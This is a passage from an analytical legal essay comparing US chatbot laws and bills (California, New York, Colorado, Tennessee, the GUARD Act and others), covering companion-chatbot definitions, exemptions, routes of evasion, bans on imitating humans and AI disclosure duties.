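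| Product | California (capability) | New York (behaviour) | GUARD Act as introduced (intent) | GUARD Act as reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Probably not, unless it starts asking about feelings | Arguable, because of "facilitate" | Arguable once a user confides in it |
| Persona app | Covered | Only if it remembers users and raises feelings unprompted | Covered | Covered |
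| Customer-service bot that chats about feelings | Arguable | Probably not | Probably not, unless the airline built it to offer comfort | Arguable |
| Talking toy | Covered | Covered if it asks how the child feels | Covered | Covered |

Surprisingly, New York's law on AI companions seems not to cover a persona app whose character declares its love every evening but asks emotional questions only when the user brings up the subject. California's definition may instead be over-inclusive, because it covers a general assistant that most people use for spreadsheets. But it also covers the person who asks that assistant to play a devoted boyfriend.

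The committee's rewrite of the GUARD Act also has a wide reach. A passenger who tells the airline's bot about a funeral has made an emotional disclosure, and a few sympathetic sentences in reply might "simulate" emotional interaction. If they do, the bill would bar a seventeen-year-old from using the bot at all. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language overly broad. The committee nevertheless approved the bill unanimously.

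### Exemptions

Exemptions remove products that a broad definition catches by accident, and a single word can change which products qualify. California exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis, internal research or technical help. New York exempts a system that a business uses "solely" for customer service, but it exempts efficiency, research and technical tools if the company "primarily" designed and marketed them for those purposes. A shop's customer service bot that also makes small talk could therefore lose its New York exemption, while a general assistant that makes a good deal of small talk could keep its exemption.

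The word "only" also leaves unclear whose use counts. If an airline deploys a bot for customer service and a lonely passenger talks to it every night, the airline will argue that the bot is used only for customer service, and the passenger's lawyer will argue that the passenger's use counts too. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that chatbots often serve several purposes and that many bills don't specify whether the primary purpose governs.

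California's exemption for video games is much stricter. A game character qualifies if it is limited to replies about the game and "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on other topics. This is written as a rule, since a character either can discuss those things or can't. A studio that scripts every line can satisfy it easily. But if a language model generates the character's replies, the studio has to show that no player will ever get the character to discuss depression, for example, and testing can't prove that.

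Voice assistants are exempt if they are stand-alone devices that neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses". Read literally, the second condition would disqualify a smart speaker whose joke makes someone laugh. A court would probably read it more narrowly, as referring to bonding with the device, but the manufacturer can't be sure of that. The talking bear clearly fails the first condition, because it remembers conversations from the previous week.

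In the five states with the wider base, the most important exemption covers tools confined to one subject. Iowa, Idaho and Nebraska exempt services whose outputs relate to a "narrow and discrete purpose". Colorado's exemption says "topic" instead of "purpose" and excludes services that can produce sexually explicit material or dialogue about suicide, self-harm or harming others. In a July 2026 letter to Colorado's attorney general, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the legislature had not defined the phrase and asked for worked examples. It thought a bot for billing questions or appointments clearly qualified for the exemption and an open-ended wellness assistant clearly did not. Tutors and workplace assistants are harder to classify, since they may start with a narrow job and then adapt to the user, remember earlier sessions and move on to other subjects.

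Operators in Colorado have little time to work out whether the law covers their chatbots. Their duties begin on 1 January 2027, and in October Crenshaw (2026) complained that the state would issue final rules only shortly before then, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

The choice between a wide definition with exemptions and a narrow definition also determines whether a law covers future products. Colorado's approach covers a new kind of chatbot unless it fits an exemption, while New York's covers it only if it does all three listed things. Schauer's restaurant example suggests that officials would find Colorado's approach easier to run, but that approach also gives companies a strong reason to fight over each exemption.

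### Lobbying over the exemptions

In March 2026, *Six states, one playbook*, a report by the AI news outlet Transformer, compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, with similar changes in the companies' favour. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. An early version of Colorado's bill, for example, excluded any program that was "a feature within another software application", web interface or computer program, as long as the larger product was not itself a conversational AI service.

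The exemption makes sense for a help chatbot in a photo editor, which might otherwise need suicide-prevention protocols. But its wording could also exempt flirtatious characters inside a messaging app, and Transformer noted that it might free Meta and Google from duties that would still apply to a company whose only product was a chatbot.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or any part Google had in the drafting. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, accused tech lobbyists of giving legislators full bill texts. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said he had seen no model bill and that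 Google had been consistent in what it wanted from lawmakers on each provision. The shared wording makes a common source likely, but legislators also often copy from each other, and Transformer's evidence doesn't establish who wrote the text.

The companies did not get every exemption they wanted. Gluck and Fryc's February chart listed Hawaii's bill among those with extensive exclusions, but Tobey and colleagues describe Hawaii's enacted law as the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or narrow uses. In Colorado, a later text from the General Assembly replaces the exemption for embedded features with one for shopping and customer support. The new exemption fits better because it describes what the harmless bots do rather than where the company has put them.

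### Routes of escape

A company can try to avoid a law's duties by relabeling its product without changing it. This works best when the law defines chatbots by their purpose. New York exempts efficiency tools, so an operator might sell an affectionate character as a "productivity coach" and argue that it designed and marketed the product for that purpose. Relabeling has no effect under California's capability test, because the coach can still meet the same social needs.

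Operators can escape a definition based on a list of features by removing just one. New York's definition joins three behaviours with "and", so an operator that drops any one of them is outside it. The easiest to drop is asking unprompted emotional questions. "Do you feel lonely tonight?" counts, but "I'm here if you want to talk" does not, because it isn't a question. If the definition used "or", an operator would have to remove all three behaviours, but the law would also cover any assistant that merely remembers its users' preferences. According to Gluck and Fryc, bills in Virginia and Tennessee make a smaller change to New York's model by counting any unprompted question, emotional or not.

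Whether an operator that removes unprompted emotional questions is evading New York's law depends on why the definition includes them. If the questions themselves lead people into dependence, removing them does what the legislature hoped. But if they only help identify companion chatbots, removing them leaves the harm in place. It isn't clear from the definition which reason its drafters had in mind.

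Users can also end up on a service that the law doesn't cover. Where a law exempts embedded chatbots, a company that owns both a companion app and a social network can close the app and offer the same characters inside the network. An operator may also bar the users who trigger the strictest duties. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta and Character.AI have both barred minors from their AI chatbots. Many lawmakers would call that a success, but a fifteen-year-old can still open a general assistant and ask it to play the lost character. Only a definition as wide as California's is likely to cover that use.

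Some duties depend on what the operator knows about the user, which gives operators a reason not to find out. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's applied the children's provisions only to account holders. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called such wording a "technical loophole", because a company may have good reason to think that an unregistered user is a child. Bagchi replied that verifying age always invades privacy. Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate age by "commercially reasonable" methods, though Georgia scales this duty to the risk from features that may produce sexually explicit content.

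The definitions already cover chatbots operated from abroad. California's law defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, wherever the company is based. But it is hard to serve papers on a small overseas developer and collect any money it owes. Better drafting won't solve that problem, and it won't help when a user downloads a model and runs it on a home computer, where there may be no operator to regulate.

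### Creative compliance and the usual remedy

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied tax and accounting in Britain, called this kind of conduct creative compliance, meaning that people satisfy the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. In one of the best-known cases, British law required a group of companies to include its subsidiaries in its accounts, and defined a subsidiary by shareholding and control of the board. Companies kept debt off the group's balance sheet by setting up businesses that they controlled in practice but that fell just outside the definition. Parliament widened the definition in 1989, and the accounting standard-setters later told companies to report the substance of a transaction whatever its legal form.

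The second of those responses resembles an anti-avoidance clause, an open-ended provision covering conduct that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Britain has had a general one for tax since 2013. It lets the tax authority cancel a tax advantage if obtaining it was a main purpose of an arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable thing to do.

A chatbot law could borrow the idea by treating a product as a companion chatbot if its operator relabelled, altered or relocated it mainly to avoid the definition and it still served users as a companion. This would catch the productivity coach and the characters moved into a messaging app. It would work badly when an operator removes a feature. An operator that deletes emotional questions because the law mentions them has acted to avoid the definition, but if the clause still covers its product, it has little reason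 to leave them out. Drafters would have to say which features they consider harmful in themselves and exempt the removal of those features.

An anti-avoidance clause also burdens honest companies. The maker of a homework tutor, for example, must consider whether its design choices might look like avoidance. Suppose the clause adds $2,000 in legal advice for each operator and stops one operator in twenty from evading the law. Its benefits exceed its costs if the average evasion would have done more than $40,000 of harm. A persona app with a million users could easily do that much harm by evading the law, but a small online shop's chatbot probably couldn't. The case for a clause is therefore stronger if it applies only to large operators, or only to duties that protect minors.

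Lawmakers can restore some certainty by controlling how officials use the clause. Britain's tax authority must seek an independent panel's opinion before it applies the general rule, and the published opinions show companies roughly where the limits are. Crenshaw asked Colorado for a notice-and-cure mechanism, which would let companies correct a violation before they are penalized. The Chamber wanted this for ordinary breaches, but it suits avoidance better, because a company that misjudged an open clause can fix its product, and one that was evading the law on purpose has to stop.

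New York's legislature has taken a more cautious approach in a bill on companion features for minors. The law firm Fox Rothschild reports that the bill passed both houses, and in July 2026 it was awaiting the governor's signature. It covers companions that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", which closes the gap left by the three-part test. One version published by the New York State Senate also lists banned features and lets the attorney general add, by regulation, "any other design feature" that simulates companionship or deceives minors.

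The last condition makes this provision less open than a true anti-avoidance clause. Operators keep the certainty of a rule because they can read the regulation before they are liable, but they can also keep using a new trick until the regulation appears. Software companies can change a chatbot in an afternoon, while the attorney general will need months to add to the list. Braithwaite's warning also applies, since every addition gives lawyers another boundary to study. An open clause works better when the trick is new and the harm is serious, because the attorney general could act on the first case.

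## Bans on imitating humans

Once lawmakers have decided which chatbots to cover, they can ban those chatbots from imitating people. Philosophers and lawyers argued for such a ban before legislatures drafted any. Their reasons affect the wording, because a ban meant to prevent deception forbids different things than one meant to prevent attachment to chatbots.

### The case for a flat ban

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the broadest proposal, in "The Problem With Counterfeit People", a May 2023 essay in The Atlantic. He wanted the law to forbid both making counterfeit people and "passing along" ones that others had made. Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, quotes the essay's main passages in *Dennett on AI*.

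Dennett's argument for a ban starts from trust. Anybody can now make a digital person who passes for real online. Teaching the public to spot fakes would help only so much, since people who have to check everyone they meet have already lost some of that trust. Democracy needs citizens who know roughly what they are consenting to, and whoever controls the counterfeits can use citizens' fears to get them to accept policies that make them even easier to manipulate. Citizens may also stop paying attention, which Dennett thought was no better. He described counterfeit people as weapons that, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

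Dennett compares AI that imitates people to forged money. Forgery harms even people who never touch a fake note, because everyone has to start checking their money, so a shopkeeper's willingness to take the note is no defence. If counterfeit people do damage in the same way, a user's enjoyment of a chatbot's company doesn't settle whether the chatbot should exist. Dennett's remedy also comes from banknotes. Many currencies carry a printed pattern, the EURion constellation, that copying machines recognise. He proposed that AI output carry a comparable watermark and that phones and computers interrupt marked messages with a warning. Anyone who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties", and makers would be liable for misuse of their products.

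Toy money is legal because nobody can spend it. Dennett's analogy to counterfeit money therefore supports a ban on passing a machine off as a person better than it supports a ban on making a machine that resembles a person, but his wording covers both.

In *The New Laws of Robotics*, law professor Pasquale proposes four rules for people who build robots and AI, including that their systems "should not counterfeit humanity". He asks whether we want a world in which people can't tell if they are dealing with a human or a machine. In *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (The Jakarta Post, 2019), he called the rule against counterfeiting humanity the most important one and cited Duplex, a Google assistant that phoned people about reservations without telling them they were talking to a computer. Pasquale also objects to humanlike bodies for robots in hospitals, schools and police stations,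 where he sees little to gain from them. This objection needs a reason other than deception, because a nurse-shaped robot with visible metal joints deceives nobody.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has written about interface design for decades, argues that imitating humans makes products worse. In "Humanizing Automation", his 2021 review of Pasquale's book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he observed that humanoid devices had consistently failed in the marketplace, and compared copying human movement with building aeroplanes that flap their wings. Since ChatGPT's release the following year, products that converse like a person have sold very well, so his argument from market failure is now weaker, at least for text.

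Shneiderman's case against chatbots that use the word "I" is stronger. He makes it in *On AI Anthropomorphism* (Shneiderman and Muller, 2023), a debate with the IBM researcher Michael Muller. Shneiderman takes a standard refusal, in which the chatbot apologises and says it can't help, and rewrites it to state that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. The new version gives the same information and names the company that made the decision. Naming the company matters most to Shneiderman, because only people and organisations can answer for what a tool does. He also thinks that giving machines human status diminishes what is special about people.

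A legal ban on AI systems using "I" would be very precise, since a program could check for violations by searching for the word. But it would need exceptions for drafts, quotations and fiction, because a user who asks for a job application needs "I am writing to apply". It would also allow "This assistant missed you today", which implies human feelings without using "I".

### What a flat ban would cost

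In reply to Shneiderman, Muller describes a programming assistant that his team built by putting a personified interface on a language model. He reports that none of its users thought it was more than a smart toaster, though they found it "transformatively helpful". Programmers using a tool at work are among the people least likely to be fooled, so we can infer little about lonely teenagers from their reactions. Muller also suspects that people reject chatbots because of poor service, whether or not the chatbots say "I". Shneiderman concedes that Siri and Alexa succeeded while using "I" and that most users don't notice the difference, but he says some strongly dislike the deceit.

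Shneiderman and Muller are closer than their debate suggests, because Muller would support strict regulation of AI that feigns humanness to fool people. They disagree about design where nobody is fooled. *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, an essay in the university magazine The Common Reader, argues for Shneiderman's side. It quotes a ChatGPT-generated defence of "I" as a "grammatical convenience" and answers that people instinctively see machines as persons, whatever the grammar is supposed to mean.

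Art gives a second reason for allowing imitation. Novelists, actors and game designers imitate people for a living, and their audiences know it. Scholars need the same freedom. With Dennett's permission, Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel worked on DigiDan, a language model trained on his writing. When experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his real answer out of five, they succeeded only about half the time. The Philosophical Disquisitions blog essay *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that this experience may have contributed to Dennett's alarm. A literal ban on making counterfeit people might have stopped the project.

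Drafters seem most likely to forget the accessibility objection. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress who had lost most of her speech to illness, addressed the House of Representatives using an AI-made copy of her own voice. A ban on synthetic human voices would have prohibited this. Dennett's ban would have allowed it because she is a real person, but his watermark might have caused phones in the room to warn that her speech was fake.

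Dennett had long argued that we may treat any system as having beliefs if doing so helps us predict what it does, an approach he called the intentional stance. A commenter at Daily Nous asked what makes a chatbot counterfeit if it is useful to treat it as a person. Others replied that a system can have beliefs in this limited sense without being a person.

### Five test cases

Five invented cases help to compare the laws and bills:

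- A general assistant replies "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" to a user who has described a bad week.
- Software phones a restaurant to book a table, in a natural voice with pauses. It never mentions that it is software, and nobody asks.
- A user asks a chatbot to play a detective in a story. The detective remarks, "I was born in Lisbon and I never sleep well."
- A user uploads a late father's messages, and a chatbot writes to the user in his manner.
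- A disabled person types, and software speaks the words in a copy of the voice that person used to have.

Several of the laws protect only minors, so the user in each case is fifteen, as is the person who answers the restaurant's phone. The sympathetic reply, the detective and the speech aid seem harmless, so a ban that catches any of them is over-inclusive. The phone agent deceives somebody, so a ban that misses it is under-inclusive. People will disagree about the imitation of the dead father, because such messages might comfort some bereaved children and make it harder for others to accept the death.

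### Tennessee's felony for training

The original text of the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) contains the widest ban that lawmakers have put into a bill. It would have made it a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder, to "knowingly train" AI to do any of eight things. The list includes conduct that few people would defend, such as encouraging suicide or homicide, but also providing emotional support, acting as a companion, and behaving so that someone would feel they could become friends with the AI. The broadest item is to "simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". An injured person could also have sued for $150,000 without proving a loss, and a court could have shut the system down until the company retrained it.

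A drafting mistake in the bill would leave its exemptions without effect. The bill copies California's definition of a companion chatbot, including the exemptions for customer service, video games and voice assistants. But those exemptions limit only the term "artificial intelligence chatbot", while the offences apply to "artificial intelligence", a much wider term that the bill defines separately. An airline's customer service bot would fall outside the narrow term but still within the wide one.

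The ban covers all five test cases. Training the assistant to sympathise means teaching it to give emotional support. The phone agent, the detective and the father all simulate human beings. So does the speech aid, because the offence covers imitating a voice and has no exception for assistive technology. "Train" includes using data to teach a system, so a prosecutor could even argue that the disabled person who recorded the voice samples took part in the crime. No prosecutor is likely to bring that case, but the company that sells the software would still have to decide whether to rely on that.

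National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) argues that the human-simulation clause describes the basic design of every major chatbot, and that developers can't train a model to converse naturally while leaving out companionship. The phrase "knowingly train" leaves room for a developer to answer that it trained its model to answer questions, and that any resemblance to a person came from the human text it learned from. That defence would be hard for most companies to sustain, because they deliberately give their models a friendly conversational manner.

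Tennessee instead enacted an amended version, which both chambers passed on 23 April 2026 and the governor signed on 22 May, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking record *SB 1493* (2026). The enacted version only requires TACIR, a state commission that advises on relations between levels of government, to conduct a study and report by 31 January 2027. According to its *Research Plan* (2026), TACIR aims to establish how large the risks of AI are, especially for children, how they arise, and which remedies would be effective and feasible.

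According to the same plan, one chatbot bill passed that session with its prohibition intact. Public Chapter 647 forbids an AI chatbot to present itself to the public as able to serve as a qualified mental health professional. Another bill on harmful chatbots became a second study, and a bill requiring safety plans failed. Legislators were therefore willing to ban a false claim about what a chatbot is, but they left humanlike behaviour for further study.

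### Bans that protect minors

Most American proposals since then leave adults alone. They differ mainly in whether they take a feature away from minors or the whole chatbot.

Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, which the consumer advocacy group drafted for legislators to copy, forbids operators ("deployers" in its text) to offer minors three "restricted human-like AI features". The first is feeling simulation, in which the chatbot represents itself as having "humanity, sentience, emotions, or desires". The second is relationship simulation, such as portraying the chatbot as a friend, romantic partner or therapist. The third is companionship nudging, which means prompting the user to come back for emotional support. Operators may offer minors a version without these features.

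Much of this is fairly easy to check. Anyone can tell that "I'm your girlfriend" portrays a romantic partner, and an inspector can search the logs for notifications urging a child to return. The word "emotions" is harder to apply. On a strict reading, "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" represents the chatbot as feeling sorry. Most English speakers hear a polite formula, and a court probably would too, but a cautious operator could train the chatbot to say "That sounds hard" instead, with very little loss. The detective character is a clearer violation, since someone who was born in Lisbon and sleeps badly claims both humanity and feelings. The model law has no exception for fiction, so it would ban harmless stories along with virtual boyfriends.

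Section 6 of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), the bill whose definition of an AI companion the committee rewrote, would require operators to block any user they find to be a minor from all AI companions, even if a parent consents. Operators would have to require accounts and verify that each user is an adult, by checking identity documents or using another commercially reasonable method. Ticking a box or typing a birth date wouldn't be enough. A violation could carry a penalty of up to $250,000.

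When a rule applies to a whole product, any doubt about the definition has greater consequences. If a general assistant counts as a companion because it sympathises with a fifteen-year-old, the fifteen-year-old also loses its help with homework. The operator's safest course is to offer minors a separate version that never responds to feelings. That version might poorly serve children who have nobody else to talk to about their feelings. The phone agent, by contrast, is probably outside section 6, because it shows no affection and does not ask people to confide in it.

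The proposals also differ in how they treat existing users. Public Citizen warns that sudden changes to chatbots have set off mental health crises in users who depended on them, and it recommends a gradual wind-down for existing users with no new sign-ups. The GUARD Act would instead require operators to freeze every existing companion account on the day it takes effect, 180 days after enactment, and unfreeze only those of verified adults. Operators could use the 180 days to prepare young users, but the bill doesn't require it, so an abrupt freeze could hurt the people the ban is meant to protect.

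The bill still needed a vote of the full Senate after it passed committee, which its sponsor announced on 30 April 2026 in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). Meanwhile, the House approved its own package (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Several senators dismissed that package as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and a Senate committee advanced competing proposals, some of them about chatbots. Congress has therefore not settled on any of these wordings.

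New York's S 9051 regulates individual outputs. According to Fox Rothschild's summary, companions may not give minors outputs that suggest the AI is human, state or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, express the AI's personal opinions, make emotional appeals, or flatter. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* also bars outputs that encourage a minor to keep the conversations secret or to avoid seeking help from appropriate adults.

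The list is detailed, but its items vary in clarity and breadth. A regulator reading a log can recognise advice to keep secrets. The ban on flattery is a standard, because somebody has to decide when praise for a school essay becomes excessive. The ban on personal opinions is clear but much too broad. It would forbid the answer "I prefer the blue one" when a fifteen-year-old asks which of two posters looks better. A maths program that begins "As your tutor" implies a professional relationship, so the phrase is unlawful if the law covers that program.

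Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State said the bill, S 9051, would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential online tools. This is not literally true, since the bill prohibits certain outputs but leaves the chatbot available to minors. The complaint has some force in practice, though, because an operator that can't reliably prevent the forbidden outputs may find it cheaper to exclude minors altogether.

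The ban protects only users whom the operator actually knows to be minors. Operators could avoid it by not learning users' ages, but the bill also requires them to use age assurance, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). The attorney general would write the rules for checking ages. Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed the bill as of July, and New York governors often wait until December to decide whether to sign bills.

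Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against all blanket bans for minors. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks legislators are copying age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media law, where they worked badly. The paper prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Because the objection is to strictness, it applies more strongly to the GUARD Act than to a model law that leaves children a working chatbot. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which in November listed about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, also records bans on minors' access separately from limits on humanlike or emotional behaviour.

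### Bans on what a chatbot could do

In 2025, California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1064 (AB 1064), which used a different wording. The bill would have barred operators from offering children any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or putting agreement with the child ahead of the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He supported the aim but warned in his veto message that restrictions this broad might unintentionally ban minors from using such products entirely. Connecticut nevertheless enacted a law in 2026 that also depends on what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of doing.

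Bans on imitating humans appeal to legislatures because nobody has to wait for a child to be harmed before acting. The difficulty is that almost any language model can produce almost any sentence. TACIR's plan similarly notes that chatbots are not perfectly consistent and that even their developers can't always predict how one will respond to a prompt.

Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million, and minors have ten million conversations with it in a year. The operator can foresee that it will encourage self-harm in about ten of them, so on a literal reading the chatbot is unlawful. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, an operator needs about three million test conversations without a failure, and the result holds only for the kinds of conversation it tested.

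A court would probably read "foreseeably" more leniently and ask whether the operator had taken sensible precautions. The law would then read like a prohibition but work as a standard of reasonable care. Lawmakers who want a rule could set a maximum failure rate on a published set of tests. They would then have to defend in public a limit such as one failure in a million, even where the failures involve children and self-harm. This may be one reason legislatures prefer the word "capable".

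Under a rule of this kind, the sympathy, detective and father cases would all be lawful if the chatbot passed the capability test and unlawful if it failed, however gentle the conversation was. The test concerns the danger of what the chatbot might say and has little to do with how human it seems.

### Bans on claiming to be human

The narrowest ban is on claiming to be human. Washington's House Bill 2225, the Conversational AI Services Act (a bill in the U.S. House) and the GUARD Act all contain one. Section 5(c) of the GUARD Act requires operators to program each chatbot so that it "does not claim to be a human being or otherwise respond deceptively when asked". This requirement applies to every publicly available chatbot and to users of any age, so it affects far more conversations than the bill's ban on companions.

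A ban on claiming to be human allows expressions of sympathy, because "I'm sorry" makes no such claim. It also allows the speech aid. Its serious gap is that it allows the phone agent, which fools the person who answers without claiming to be human. The Duplex calls that troubled Pasquale would have complied as long as nobody asked whether the caller was human. Lawmakers can close the gap by requiring the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, as the GUARD Act does.

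Whether a chatbot playing a detective may say "I was born in Lisbon" depends on the grammar of the clause. If "when asked" applies only to responding deceptively, then the chatbot may never claim to be human, and the line looks like a violation. If it applies to both halves, the detective may claim to be human until the user asks whether he is a real person. The second reading is the sensible one, and a few more words would make it certain. A statute could provide that when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, it may not claim to be human or deny being AI, even during a role-play. The user would get an honest answer and could then return to the story. Some users would find the interruption annoying, and some would ask only in character, but it would last only a sentence or two.

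The father's case raises the same question more harshly. "It's Dad" is literally a claim to be human. Under the improved wording, the chatbot could write it but would have to answer truthfully if the child asked whether it was really him. Anyone who thinks a grieving fifteen-year-old shouldn't have such a chatbot at all will consider the ban far too narrow. China's ban on virtual relatives for minors suits that aim better.

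Even this ban needs some tolerance for error. If users ask a chatbot whether it is human 200,000 times a month and it answers honestly 99.99% of the time, it will give about 20 false answers. At the GUARD Act's maximum of $250,000 for each violation, the operator could owe $5,000,000 a month. A judge is very unlikely to impose that much, but the bill requires programming that will "ensure" an honest answer, which suggests that a near-perfect record isn't good enough. A limit on the error rate would work better here than under the capability test, because testers can cheaply ask a chatbot whether it is human many thousands of times, in every language it speaks.

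### How the wordings compare

In the table, a law is too broad if it covers a harmless case and too narrow if it misses the phone agent. The table applies the GUARD Act's ban on companions separately from its ban on claiming to be human. The entries are again interpretations.

| Wording | Sympathetic reply | Phone agent | Detective role-play | Late father | Speech aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: no counterfeit people | Arguable | Banned | Arguable | Arguable | Allowed, though a watermark might flag it |
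| Tennessee SB 1493 as introduced | Banned (too broad) | Banned | Banned (too broad) | Banned | Banned (too broad) |
| Model law on features for minors | Arguable | Arguable | Banned (too broad) | Banned | Allowed |
| GUARD Act: no companions for minors | Arguable | Probably allowed (too narrow) | Arguable | Banned | Allowed |
| New York S 9051 | Arguable | Probably allowed (too narrow) | Probably banned (too broad) | Banned | Allowed |
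| AB 1064: no foreseeable capability for harm | Depends on the chatbot's other abilities | Allowed (too narrow) | Depends on its other abilities | Depends on its other abilities | Allowed |
| No claiming to be human | Allowed | Allowed unless asked (too narrow) | Arguable | Arguable | Allowed |

Over-inclusion is worst in Tennessee's bill, which bans all three harmless cases. The bans for minors don't cover the speech aid because they regulate chatbots, and a device that speaks a person's own words isn't one. They can cover fictional characters, which drafters could fix by exempting characters that a user asks for, but the exemption would also allow a chatbot to play the boyfriend that a fifteen-year-old asks for. Most of these bans don't cover the phone agent because it is designed to book a table, not to win anyone's affection. Such an agent can deceive people without making them attached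 to it, and wording aimed at either deception or attachment tends to miss the other.

### What a bright line can hold

These laws differ largely in one verb. The GUARD Act bars a chatbot from *claiming* to be human, the model law from *representing* itself as having humanity, New York from *suggesting* that it is human, and Tennessee from *simulating* a human being. Anyone can find a claim in a log, but whether a chatbot suggests that it is human depends on how the reader interprets its words. Simulation is a matter of degree, and even one fluent reply simulates a human to some extent.

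Of the ways a chatbot can imitate a human, claiming to be one is the best suited to a bright-line rule. The claim is false whoever the user is, so applying the rule takes no expert judgment. As long as the rule exempts fiction, even a crude version does little harm, because users lose almost nothing when a chatbot can't lie about being human.

A bright line for voice and appearance is possible but usually a mistake. If lawmakers required every synthetic voice to sound robotic, inspectors could check compliance in seconds, but the rule would have taken away Wexton's voice. An exception for assistive speech would help her but leave everyone else who listens to a voice assistant, including people who can't use a screen, with a worse voice. It makes more sense to let the voice sound natural and have the system identify itself.

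Warmth is hard to regulate with a bright line because it varies by small degrees. A chatbot might say "That sounds hard", "I'm sorry, that sounds hard", "I hate that this happened to you" or "I've been thinking about you all day". Most people would allow the first and object to the last, at least for a child, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between them. A legislature can ban particular declarations, such as telling a minor "I love you" or "I miss you", but an operator can then train the chatbot to write "The evenings are quiet without you", which a list of banned phrases is unlikely to cover.

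Bright-line rules can cover relationships only in part. A rule can name types of relationship, as China's ban on virtual partners and relatives and the model law's list of friends, romantic partners and therapists do. But it can't capture the closeness those names describe, because a chatbot that remembers everything a teenager has confided over a year may matter more to them than one that calls itself a best friend.

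## Duties to disclose that a user is talking to AI

Most of the bans don't cover the phone agent that books a table, because it neither claims to be human nor tries to win anyone's affection. A disclosure duty suits this agent better because someone must tell the person on the line that a machine is calling. Lawmakers have taken four main approaches to who must give the notice, when, and in what form. In 2018, California let people who use deceptive bots avoid liability by disclosing them. New York later set the times when a companion chatbot must show a notice. California's SB 243 requires a notice when a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The European Union requires one from almost any AI system that converses with people, unless it is obvious that the system is AI.

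### California's first bot law

Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001) has been in force since July 2019. Its core, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is only three sentences long. To win a case under it, a prosecutor has to prove all of the following:

- A bot communicated with a person in California online. A bot is an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".
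- Whoever used the bot intended to mislead that person about its artificial identity.
- They did so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- They wanted to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The third element narrows the law a great deal. Suppose a cosmetics company runs an account called Dana that replies to people who ask about skin cream. If Dana posts "I've used this for a year and my rash is gone", the company has hidden that Dana is software and lied about the cream to sell it. If Dana posts only that the cream costs $12 and the shop closes at six, the company has still hidden that Dana is software, but the post is probably lawful because everything in it is true.

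All four elements are questions of fact, so SB 1001 is closer to a rule than to a standard. It is still expensive to enforce, because three of the four concern intent. A prosecutor would need internal messages or design documents to show why a company gave its bot a human name, whereas an inspector can count hours in a log.

The scope of the commercial part is also uncertain. Sampson and Van Eecke, in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*, report that people have generally read it to include any customer-service bot. The wording could also be read more narrowly, since a bot that traces a lost parcel isn't trying to sell anything.

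SB 1001 forbids a kind of deception but doesn't require anyone to disclose that a bot is a bot. The section's second sentence makes disclosure a safe harbour, which protects anyone who discloses from liability if the notice is clear, conspicuous and "reasonably designed to inform". A company that isn't sure how a court would read its intentions can be much more certain of its legal position by adding one line of text. The safe harbour doesn't help somebody running a thousand fake supporters before an election, because the supporters wouldn't persuade anyone if they were labelled as bots.

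California's bot law does not say who should enforce it. Its first draft would have required online platforms to take users' reports of undisclosed bots, respond quickly and report regularly to the state's Attorney General, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018). The version in force exempts service providers of online platforms, as Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) points out, so the Attorney General gets no such reports.

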